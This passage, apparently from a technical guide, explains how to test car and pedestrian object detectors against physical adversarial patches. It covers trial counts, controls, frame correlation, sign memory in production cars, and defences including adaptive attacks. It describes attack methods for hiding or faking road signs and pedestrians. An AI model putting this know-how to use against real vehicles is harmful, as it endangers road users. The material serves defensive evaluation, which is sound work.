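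The significance of a miss depends on the car's speed. In the test by Cao and colleagues, the detector YOLOv4-tiny lost the pedestrian at about 4 metres and did not detect them again before the car arrived, a gap of 69 frames or 2.3 seconds. A car takes about two seconds to cover 4 metres at 7 km/h, but less than a third of a second, or about nine frames, at 50 km/h. At 50 km/h it also can't stop within 4 metres, even if the detector reports the pedestrian.

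Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they thought successful attacks from farther away were unlikely to be very dangerous. That is reasonable at walking pace, but at town speeds the dangerous misses happen farther out, where the car still has time to brake. The 69-frame gap is good evidence that a patch can hide someone nearby, but we can infer little from it about a car at normal speed.

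The test should also cover several lighting conditions. When Hingun and colleagues stopped adjusting the patch to match the light in each photograph, the attack's success rate rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and by 23 on another detector. A test at noon under a clear sky therefore shouldn't replace tests at dusk, in rain or under headlights.

Each added variable multiplies the number of trials. Three distances and three angles make nine combinations, or 180 trials at 20 per combination. Adding three lighting conditions and two speeds brings the total to 54 combinations and 1,080 trials for one patch and one detector. A tester who can't run that many should reduce the number of combinations before reducing the number of trials for each.

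### Controls

A control is a trial that is the same except for the factor under test. For a patch, the simplest control is the same person or sign without it. Yan and colleagues used this control, which shows that the detector normally works in that setting but can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering someone's chest with a square of paper.

The blank sheet that Cao and colleagues used is better, because it covers the same area. The detector reported the person holding it with a score above 0.9. Cao and colleagues also kept the car, camera, pedestrian and road the same and filmed within one period of the day. The blank sheet lacks colour and contrast, so a third control should be a meaningless pattern in similar colours.

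In their own digital tests, patches of random noise "succeeded" in 16 to 23 per cent of images, depending on the detector. On YOLOv4, noise succeeded in 18 per cent and the computed patch in 31 per cent, a difference of 13 points. Someone who saw only the 31 per cent would credit the attack with more than twice the effect it had.

Tests of appearing attacks need the same control. Braunegg and colleagues found that square patches often made detectors report a kite and round ones a doughnut, and they suggest that the bright colours may explain the kites. A plain coloured card of the same shape might have produced some of these detections, but every photograph in their collection contains an adversarial patch, so the photographs can't show how many.

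A test that finds no weakness needs another control to show that the attack works. If a laboratory prints a patch badly, even a weak detector will pass. The laboratory should therefore test the same printed patch, in the same session, on a model that the patch is known to fool.

The order of trials also matters. If all the control drives take place in the morning and all the patch drives in the afternoon, the position of the sun could cause a difference in the results. Randomizing the order prevents this.

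### How many trials

Suppose a patch hides a stop sign on all of three drives. The true success rate could still be far below 100 per cent, because a patch that works half the time will work three times running in one test out of eight. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated tests. When all $n$ trials succeed, the exact two-sided interval runs from a lower bound $L$ up to 100 per cent, where

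$$L^n=0.025,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=0.025^{1/n}$$

For three successes in three trials, $L$ is about 29 per cent. By the same reasoning, no successes in three trials gives an upper bound of about 71 per cent. If a laboratory drives past a patched sign three times and the detector finds it each time, the laboratory still hasn't ruled out a patch that fools the detector on seven drives in ten.

Twenty trials are much more informative. Twenty successes in 20 give a lower bound of about 83 per cent for the success rate, and 18 in 20 give an interval from 68 to 99 per cent. At each distance and angle, the design by Yan and colleagues could therefore distinguish a patch that nearly always works from one that works half the time. But they give the individual success rates only in a chart, and they don't name the detector in their account of the physical trials.

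Comparing a patch with a control also takes more than three drives of each. The detector might miss the sign on all three drives with the patch and on none with the control. If the patch had no effect and three of the six drives were going to fail anyway, that result would still occur by chance one time in 20. With four drives of each and four failures, the chance is one in 70.

Showing that failures are rare is harder still. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $0.99^n$. This first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials, so a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to show, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. The table gives the numbers for other targets, and for plans that allow one failure:

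| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

At five minutes each, 299 drives take about 25 hours and cover only one set of conditions. If the 299 drives mix easy and hard conditions, the result is an average, which can hide a serious weakness at one distance.

### Why frames are not separate trials

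A ten-second drive filmed at 30 frames a second produces 300 images, but not 300 independent trials, because neighbouring frames show the same patch, person and street in almost the same light. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

Treating the 69-frame gap as 69 separate successes would give a lower bound of 95 per cent for the patch's success rate, but treating it as one successful drive gives a lower bound of 2.5 per cent, which is almost no information about the next drive. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the frames are separate successes, and reporting the longest gap is sensible because tracking software can bridge short gaps but not long ones. But they don't say how many times they repeated the drive, so the result is best read as a demonstration that such a gap can happen.

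A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent trials a set of related ones is worth. With $n$ frames in total, $m$ frames in each drive, and a correlation of $\rho$ between frames from the same drive, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten drives of 300 frames each produce 3,000 frames. If the correlation between results within a drive is 0.5, those frames provide about as much information as 20 independent trials, or as ten if every frame in a drive gives the same result.

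To draw conclusions about an attack method, the tester needs several patterns, printed separately and tried in several places. Even a hundred separate drives can't make up for testing only one patch, a limit that also applied to the false-sign posters of Ma and colleagues. Conditions also need to vary between trials, because 20 pictures of a volunteer standing still would be closer to one trial than to 20. Yan and colleagues call their 20 trials independent but don't explain what changed from one to the next.

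### The pass mark and the record

Before the first trial, a tester should write down the number of trials, the pass mark and the reasons for discarding a trial, such as a lorry blocking the view. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to stop after a good run or to discount an awkward failure afterwards. As the table shows, a test that allows at most one failure needs 473 trials, planned from the start. Starting with 299 and adding more after a failure until the results look right gives the detector extra chances to pass.

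The pass mark should be based on misses both with and without the patch. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) defines robustness as a model's usefulness under attack divided by its usefulness when not under attack. This ratio is convenient for comparing products, but it can give a bad detector the higher score. Suppose one detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians without patches and 57 with them, while another finds 98 and 88. The first has the better ratio (0.95 against 0.90) but misses 43 patched pedestrians, compared with 12 for the second.

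An attack success rate is similarly incomplete, because it usually leaves out objects that the detector misses even without an attack. In one test by Hingun and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 20 per cent of signs without a patch and 51 per cent with a small patch, while the attack success rate was 39 per cent. A buyer needs both miss rates as well as the attack success rate.

The record should include the raw video from every trial, the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the confidence threshold, the camera settings, and the measured distance, angle and light. These measurements are hard to recover later. Braunegg and colleagues didn't measure angles when they took their photographs, so three people later judged each picture as head-on, angled or severely angled. All three agreed on only about 70 per cent of the pictures.

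Raw video also lets the tester run an updated version of the detector on footage from earlier test drives. This works properly only if the video comes from the product's own camera. Cao and colleagues filmed with a phone inside the car, which was enough for comparing published detectors but wouldn't reproduce the footage from a car maker's camera. Replayed video can't show whether the updated car would have braked.

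### Public test sets

A tester can start with public test sets, each of which covers a different part of the problem. APRICOT has 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, which 20 volunteers took on their phones in the summer of 2019. It covers only appearing attacks, and its patches target three detectors of that period. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added more accurate boxes and outlines of the patches to APRICOT, which help in testing software that finds and removes patches.

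REAP, a collection by Hingun and colleagues, has 14,651 road signs in photographs from around the world. They expanded it in 2023 from 11 broad groups of signs to 100 classes. REAP applies patches to the signs digitally, so a tester can compute new ones against a current detector, which the fixed photographs in APRICOT don't allow.

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors for simulated scenes, and its public code accepts new attacks and detectors. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has also funded work on defences and ways to evaluate them.

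All three test sets are older than the newest detectors, such as YOLO26. That matters least for REAP and PADetBench, because a tester can add a new model to them. A good result on APRICOT mainly shows that a detector isn't fooled by patches from 2019 that were designed for other models.

### Repeating a published attack

A tester who wants to use a newer attack has to rebuild it from a paper and its code. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tried to rebuild one at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They chose GRAPHITE, an attack on road-sign classifiers, because it had better documentation and code than most. The GRAPHITE paper left out several settings, which they found only in the code, and they had to fix faults in the code.

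Their own version then had an average success rate of 75.4 per cent over simulated views, close to the original's 77.5 per cent. But these were the same kinds of view used to compute the patches. With a different set of views, the rate fell to 55 per cent. It fell to between 7 and 18 per cent when they also simulated small errors in printing and placing the patch, camera noise, and changes of light, colour and perspective.

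They also printed patches and fixed them to a real stop sign in a laboratory, where moving the camera slightly could make the attack succeed or fail. They concluded that they had failed to produce reliable physical patches despite their expertise, and that attacks on real roads would take considerable resources.

This is some reassurance about casual attackers, but a tester who fails to rebuild an attack could wrongly conclude that the detector resists it. Hamon and Junklewitz see shared libraries of attacks, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, as an important step towards consistent testing.

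### Signs of a bad test

A buyer can often spot a weak test from the vendor's report alone. A success or failure rate has no clear meaning unless the report includes a control and specifies whether a trial was a frame, a drive or a patch. Results from a single lighting condition apply only to that condition.

Excellent results are harder to interpret when a test uses only known patches. In the tests by Hingun and colleagues, a hardened version of the detector DINO missed 9.4 per cent of ordinary signs but only 1.8 per cent of signs with a small adversarial patch, even though a patch shouldn't make a sign easier to find. They suspected that the model had overfitted to some of its training patches. It also withstood the other attacks they tried, but they called for more research before anyone relied on the result. A vendor that trains and tests on the same family of patches could get equally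 good figures from a detector that a new pattern would fool.

Short video clips are the weakest evidence, whether they come from a vendor showing that its product works or a researcher showing that it doesn't. A clip proves only that something happened once. The buyer should ask how many drives the tester made, how many ended the same way, and whether uncut video of the other drives is available.

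## From an error in one frame to a failure of the whole product

In one simulation, a patch hid a stop sign from a car's detector in 62 per cent of video frames. The car drove past the stop line on all ten runs at 35 mph (56 km/h) and on none at 25 mph (40 km/h). The patch, the detector and the frame-level success rate were the same at both speeds. The results differed because the car had to start braking farther from the sign at 35 mph.

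### The frames that matter for braking

A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a steady rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the detector first finds the stop sign when the car is closer than that, the car will cross the stop line. Misses from very far away matter little, as long as the detector finds the sign while the car can still stop. The outcome depends on the frames between these two ranges, and a detection rate averaged over the whole approach can hide misses in them.

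Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how failures to detect stop signs affect a whole driving system. They printed full-size signs carrying three published hiding attacks, one by Eykholt and colleagues, one by Zhao and colleagues, and a newer one called FTE. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often a detector found each sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a simulated sign. In each frame, software randomly kept or dropped the detection according to the rate measured for that distance. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

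The five pairings of attack and detector succeeded in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, and in about 45 per cent on average. Yet none of them made the car cross the stop line at any speed from 25 to 35 mph at which it stopped for an ordinary sign. Under the attack by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the detector still found the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres, and the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. The tracker had therefore registered the sign while there was still time to brake.

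The highest rate, 71 per cent, also overstates the patch's effect. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, including the five beyond 20 metres, which count as almost complete successes for the attack even though the detector, YOLO v2, never found an ordinary stop sign at those distances. In the four nearer ranges, the detector missed the altered sign in 35 per cent of frames on average and the ordinary sign in 24 per cent.

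### How a modest change in frames became a large change in stops

Wang and colleagues then adapted two of the attacks to the way a car approaches a sign. Earlier attack software had practised on every apparent size of the sign equally often. But a sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car moving at constant speed records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. If $s$ is the sign's size in pixels, the share of frames near that size follows

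$$p(s)\propto\frac{1}{s^2}$$

A car therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels as near 100. The new patches followed this distribution and concentrated on distances where detecting the sign could still affect whether the car stopped in time.

| Attack and detector | Frames in which the sign was hidden, before and after | Runs past the stop line after the change |
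|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 0% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Before the change, none of these runs had ended past the stop line. Most of the benefit came from hiding the sign at the right distances, so the frame-level rates rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. The last patch in the table still failed at 25 mph because it hid the sign in only 4 per cent of frames between 10 and 15 metres, just before the car had to brake. After a further adjustment, it succeeded in one run in ten at that speed.

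The finding that the original attacks never worked depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues also ran the original FTE patch at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which lengthens the stopping distance from 20 to 36 metres. The car crossed the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another open driving platform, whereas with hard braking it stopped every time under both. A car designed to brake smoothly has to detect the sign earlier, when a patch is more likely to hide it.

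Results were also worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. An existing T-shirt attack led to a collision in 47 per cent of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and the adapted version did so in 82 per cent. The researchers inserted the patterns into video digitally. They also give no collision rate for someone in an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions may have had nothing to do with the pattern.

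Another weakness of the simulation is that it dropped detections independently from one frame to the next, whereas real misses tend to come in runs. A tracker loses a sign more easily during a long run of misses and picks it up more easily during a long run of detections, so the simulated rates could be too high or too low. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, also warns that researchers often connect a few standard algorithms to stand in for a driving system, while real systems switch between algorithms according to the situation. One published attack relies on the car predicting a false path for a parked vehicle, but Apollo makes no predictions for static objects.

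### Tracking can help either side

A tracker's protection against missed detections depends heavily on its settings. Jia and colleagues calculated that a patch has to succeed in at least 98 per cent of frames to remove an object from a tracker that drops a track after 60 missed frames. At 98 per cent, if frames were independent, the chance of 60 consecutive misses would be only about 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that Apollo drops a track after six missed frames. Under the same assumption, a patch that succeeds in 80 per cent of frames has a 26 per cent chance of causing six misses in a row.

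Remembering missing objects for a long time can also cause errors. Jia and colleagues designed an attack called "tracker hijacking" that makes the detector report an object's box slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treats the shift as movement and predicts that the object will keep moving that way. When the attack ends, the object's real position may be too far from the prediction to match it. For up to 60 frames, the tracker then follows a car that isn't there, and it needs several detections before it starts tracking the real car as a new object.

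In tests on 20 recorded driving scenes, the attack nearly always worked when it fooled three consecutive frames. Attacks that only hid the object for three frames succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The attack altered the recorded video digitally, frame by frame, and a printed patch would have to place the false box just as precisely as the camera moved. Still, the result means testers can't assume that three bad frames are harmless.

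### Tests on four production cars

Wang and colleagues ended their simulation study by calling for tests on commercial systems, and members of the same group ran some. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) reports tests of four car models that read traffic signs and show them to the driver. Earlier tests on commercial cars had each used a single model, sometimes an unidentified one.

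The researchers used stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, with the same three hiding attacks as before. They chose these attacks as the most likely to work on a commercial car, because no others had hidden physical signs from models the attackers couldn't inspect. They computed patches for each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. (A full set would be 48, so some cars presumably don't display both signs.) They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph (8 km/h) in sunny weather. An attack failed if the sign appeared on the car's display.

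Two of the 30 combinations (6.67 per cent) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks. In both, the patches fooled the same car's stop-sign function on all three drives. The FTE attack had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but that result did not generalise to the range of cars tested here.

The average of 6.67 per cent therefore describes none of the cars well. No attack worked on three of them, while the fourth never showed a stop sign on drives with either of two patches. If the researchers tried all six stop-sign patches on that car, a third of them worked. Three drives each are too few to establish a precise rate from either the successes or the failures.

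The results are also hard to compare with the 51.6 per cent, because attack papers usually count frames and these tests counted whole drives. A patch that hides a sign in half the frames could easily fail on every drive. The drop reflects both the change of measure and the difficulty of transferring an attack to an unknown product. Because the researchers watched the display, the tests establish that one car didn't show its driver a stop sign, but not that any car would have driven through a junction.

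### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars keep signs in memory after the signs are hidden. They parked a car in front of a stop sign, left the sign visible for 1 to 3 seconds, then covered it. In three of the four models, the sign was still on the display 60 seconds later. The researchers call this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the sign's type and location until it has passed the place where the sign applies.

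A tracker with the settings above drops a missing object within two seconds, but a stored sign can persist through more than a minute of missed detections. One successful detection early in the approach may therefore be enough to defeat a hiding attack. Storing signs also makes the system more vulnerable to an appearing attack, because one false detection can put a nonexistent sign into memory.

Two attacks with the same frame-level success rate can have opposite effects on the whole system. Suppose a patch has no effect during the first half of a car's approach and works in every frame of the second half, giving it a frame-level success rate of 50 per cent. If the patch is meant to hide a stop sign, the attack fails completely because the car detects and stores the sign during the first half. If it is meant to create a false sign, the attack succeeds completely because the car stores the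 false sign during the second half.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a measure of success for the whole system. They divide the approach into stretches of length $v\times t$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the shortest time in which it can memorize a sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, and an appearing attack in at least one. If the stretches are independent of each other, the overall chances are

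$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m}h_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of stretches, $h_i$ is the chance that the hiding attack succeeds in stretch $i$, and $a_i$ is the chance that the appearing attack succeeds there.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to memorize a sign. A hiding attack must succeed at all ten, so one that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10}$). An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so one that works 10 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds overall 65 per cent of the time ($1-0.9^{10}$). To reach 90 per cent overall, the hiding attack would have to work about 99 per cent of the time at each chance, and the appearing attack only 21 per cent.

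Independence between frames is an extreme assumption. At the other extreme, a patch works for the whole approach or not at all, perhaps because of the light that day, and the overall rates are the same as the per-frame rates, 90 per cent for hiding and 10 per cent for appearing. Real approaches probably fall in between, so a tester should count whole drives whenever possible and use the formula only as a guide.

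The new measure lowers many published success rates. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the rate for hiding attacks designed with full knowledge of the target model, it fell from about 56 to about 7 per cent. Some refinements that had raised an attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points under the old measure raised it by only 1 point under the new one. Nobody has checked these calculated rates by driving a car with each patch.

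Memory also makes the speed of a test important. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. If it needs one second to memorize a sign, it gets 13 chances at the lower speed and two at the higher. The hypothetical hiding attack above, which works 90 per cent of the time at each chance, would work at every chance in 25 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 81 per cent at 25 mph. Tests at walking pace may therefore have made the four cars look more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be in traffic.

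Testers also have to stop one drive from affecting the next. If a car stores a stop sign during a control drive, it may display the sign again when the tester returns with a patch, and the attack will seem to have failed. In their tests on production cars, Ma and colleagues drove away from the site after each trial and made sure the car's memory was clear before starting again.

The same reasoning applies to other products that act on a single detection. If a surveillance system raises an alarm whenever it detects a person in any frame, a patterned coat has to hide its wearer in every frame. Requiring several seconds of continuous detection makes false alarms rarer but hiding easier.

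### Whether memory explains the results

Sign memory is a good reason to expect hiding attacks to fail more often on cars than in papers. But it does not appear to be the main reason that some cars resisted the attacks and others didn't. The car that had no memory for stop signs resisted every attack, and the only car that the patches fooled did have it.

So memory doesn't explain the pattern in this sample. The patches must have kept the car that failed from storing the stop sign at any point in three slow approaches, which suggests that they transferred unusually well to that car's detector. The car without memory must have resisted the patches for some other reason. Its detector may have had little in common with the two surrogates, or its tracker may have needed only a few frames in which the sign was detected.

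Four cars are too few to choose between these explanations, and memory may still have prevented failures in some of the other cars where patches worked during part of the approach. An outsider who sees only the display can't tell whether the detector was never fooled or was fooled most of the time and memory compensated. A vendor could find out by repeating the drives and recording the detector's boxes alongside the display. The difference matters because a later software update that shortened the memory could expose a weak detector.

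### How much of the market four cars represent

The researchers say that the systems they tested can account for at least 33.2 per cent of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is based on the sales of whole brands, so it is not a direct count of the systems that behave like the cars in the test. The researchers tested one model from each brand, and some of the brand's other models may have a different camera supplier, different software or no sign recognition at all.

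The figure also counts a decoy brand. To keep manufacturers anonymous, the researchers listed five car models but tested only four of them. Including the fifth brand raises the total above the share of the four tested, so "at least" is unjustified. The true share could conceivably be higher if several brands buy the same camera module from one supplier, but the paper's sales figures aren't enough to establish that.

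One car in the sample clearly failed, and several others resisted the same patches. This is better evidence that cars differ than that most cars are safe. A result from one car, whether it failed or resisted, can't be generalized to the market.

### False signs and late detections

Attacks that create false signs have produced stronger results on production cars. The posters designed by Ma and colleagues fooled the displays of two cars on nearly every drive, and sign memory may be part of the reason. Their false stop signs succeeded in a much smaller share of frames at night, but they argue that sign memory could raise the whole system's night-time success rate to 100 per cent. This is plausible, but they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon.

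An appearing attack can still fail if it works too late. Ma and colleagues also tested their own false stop sign and three older ones in a driving simulator, running each ten times. The car stopped every time for their sign and never for the older ones. One of the older signs was by Zhao and colleagues. Outdoors, even the detector it was designed for recognized it only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to respond. The newer sign worked from 30 metres.

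### What maps and other checks change

A car may also have a map that records where stop signs are. If it relies on the map when the camera doesn't detect a sign, hiding the sign from the camera is not enough to make the car miss it. A temporary sign on a test site won't be on any map, so a car that misses it there might still stop at a real junction. If a car does stop at a real junction, it might be only because of the map. Testers should therefore try both mapped and unmapped signs.

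Maps are less useful against false signs, because a car that ignored every sign missing from the map would also ignore real signs for roadworks and new speed limits. The two cars in the tests by Ma and colleagues displayed the false signs despite whatever map data they had.

Satellite positioning can provide a similar check on steering. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in a driving simulator to try to make three complete, unmodified driving programs stop or steer out of their lane. Two of the programs have a rule, outside the machine-learning model, that compares the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steers towards that point if the path points too far away from it. Some patches that fooled the model therefore failed to misdirect the car.

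Attacks that made a car stop carried over from one program to another more easily than attacks on steering, probably because a stopped car is still on its route, so a rule about direction would not detect the error. Such checks catch only particular errors, and a vendor who claims that its product cross-checks the camera should be able to name them.

Some newer driving systems use end-to-end models, which learn to turn camera images directly into driving decisions, so there is no separate detector to check. According to *AD$^2$* (2026), researchers have done very little to measure how well such systems withstand attacks in closed-loop tests, where the car's own movements determine what its camera sees next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between frame errors and driving errors as a reason to run such tests on physical vehicles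 as well.

### The driver as a last check

A driver-assistance system may fail to show a patched stop sign on the dashboard, but people can usually still read the sign, and an attentive driver will stop for it. The danger is greater if the driver relies on the display, or if the car normally brakes for signs by itself and the driver expects it to.

A false sign may make the car brake suddenly on an open road. The driver then has to realize that there is no reason to stop and override the car before someone runs into the back of it. The survey by Ma and colleagues suggests that most people would probably recognize the mistake if they saw the poster clearly. But respondents judged a picture in a questionnaire, which is much easier than judging a roadside poster while the car is braking.

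None of these studies measured how drivers react. Wong and colleagues explicitly assume a car without human involvement, so their attacker doesn't need to disguise the patch. Tests in a driving simulator could safely measure how often people notice a missing or false sign and how long they take to correct the car. Until someone runs such tests for a particular product, its vendor has no measured basis for counting the driver as protection against these attacks.

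## Reducing the weakness, and what each defence guarantees

A vendor that can't count on the driver to catch an error has to make the product harder to fool. Retraining the detector is usually the first option to consider, because a retrained model needs no more computing per frame than the old one. The vendor can also clean each image before detection, use a method with a mathematical guarantee, or add another kind of sensor.

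### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between finding the change $\delta$ to an image that raises the loss most and adjusting the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its correct set of boxes, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the simulated attacker can make. If $\Delta$ contains only small squares, the detector may still miss a person in a patterned coat.

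*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains detectors on images altered in two ways. For about half of the labelled objects in an image, the software places a square at a random position near the middle of the object, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and alters only the half that affect the loss most. The position is random so that the model can't use the square to work out where the bounding box should go. The software then adds noise across the whole image, too faint for people to notice. One pass through the network supplies the gradients for both the attack and the weights, so the method needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

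They tested a Faster R-CNN detector on images of people, using the printed patch by Thys and colleagues and two attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, that cover a person's clothes with a pattern. The attacker had full knowledge of each defended model. The scores are average precision (AP), the single-class version of mAP, so they are not the percentage of people detected:

| Training | No attack | Printed patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
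|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point on these photographs. On the computer-generated scenes used for the clothing tests, it scored higher than the ordinary model even without an attack (92.5 against 86.4).

Training on plain square patches alone did not help. It gave an AP of 35.4 against the printed patch, slightly worse than no defence, and below 2 against both kinds of clothing. Adding the faint noise raised AP against the printed patch to 72.8, and concentrating on the most sensitive small squares produced most of the improvement against clothing. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that it "trained on adversarial patches".

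The benefit also varies between detectors. PBCAT raised the AP of FCOS, a one-stage detector, against the printed patch only from 53.9 to 58.0. It raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 2.4 to 56.3, but AdvTexture clothing still reduced that detector's AP to 16.8. Li and colleagues left out YOLO because their method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection. They knew of no such network for YOLO, so a vendor with a YOLO product would have to train one first.

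The only physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. Li and colleagues report that the retrained detector found the people in "most frames", but they give no count. They argue that digital tests are enough because printing weakens an attack. That is a fair argument about these patterns, but digital tests don't replace a test with the product's own camera.

### Finding and removing patches

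A vendor can also remove suspicious regions from the image before detection, without changing the detector. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. NAPGuard uses a second detector, trained to find patches. PAD uses a large segmentation model to divide the image into regions, then removes those whose content doesn't fit the rest.

The developers of these defences tested them on different patches and detectors, which made their results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, put 11 defences through a common set of tests. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, and pasted them into photographs from two standard collections. The resulting dataset, APDE, has 94,000 images, compared with about 1,000 in APRICOT. Without a defence, the detectors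 had an average AP of 30.7 for people under hiding attacks. The nine defences in the main ranking raised it to the following levels:

| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP for any attack and detector | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
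| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 |

The top three are almost level on average, but NutNet has a much better worst case. It uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to spot regions that don't match. Several of the others are too slow for a moving vehicle. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds to process each one, and even SAC, the fastest defence, took longer than that on the benchmark's computer.

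A defence that is good at finding patches isn't always good at protecting the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately. NutNet was only average at locating them, but attackers succeeded least often against it. A buyer should therefore ask how many people the detector finds after the defence has cleaned up the image, rather than how many patches the defence finds.

Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, were hard to remove. NAPGuard raised AP by less than three points against one kind, but those patches had done little damage, since the undefended detectors still scored 71. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the range of patches used to train the defences. Retraining on APDE helped, but the benefit doesn't always extend to new patterns. Against a type of patch absent from the training images, retraining raised NAPGuard's score from 52 to 73, but Ad-YOLO's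 only from 18 to 22.

For the physical trial, the team printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and at five light levels. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 to 85 per cent between 3 and 9 metres. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. The trial produced only 540 frames, or 18 for each patch, so each combination of distance, angle and light has few frames. The weakening with distance was seen in patches not designed for long range, and Wang and colleagues had already shown with stop signs that an attacker can choose the distances at which a pattern works best.

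PAD did much worse in this trial than expected from its digital score, and many of the other defences overtook it. It removed the printed patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too. The detector then missed those people, which is what the attacker wanted. A defence like this can cause misses even when there is no attack, so a tester should also run it on ordinary footage and count the people it removes.

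### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

The patches in APDE were designed to fool the detectors, with no allowance for any defence. An attacker who knows that the product cleans its images can include the cleaning step, $g$, in the calculation:

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[\max_{b}\,s_b\big(g(x_v(p))\big)\Big]$$

This is the hiding objective, except that the software now looks for a pattern $p$ that still lowers the score after cleaning. Against LGS, the attacker can make the pattern smoother, so that the defence has fewer sharp changes to detect.

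Designing a patch against a particular defence can make that defence much less effective. In the APDE tests, Faster R-CNN had an average AP for people of 80.6 with LGS and 85.8 with NAPGuard. When Li and colleagues redesigned the patch by Thys and colleagues against each defence, the figures were 24.1 and 47.0. The two teams used different patches and versions of the detector, so the attacker's knowledge of the defence may not explain the whole difference. But in Li and colleagues' test, the detector scored higher with no defence (37.3) than with LGS. Against adversarial clothing, none of the ten defences that Li and colleagues don't class as adversarial training scored above 6.

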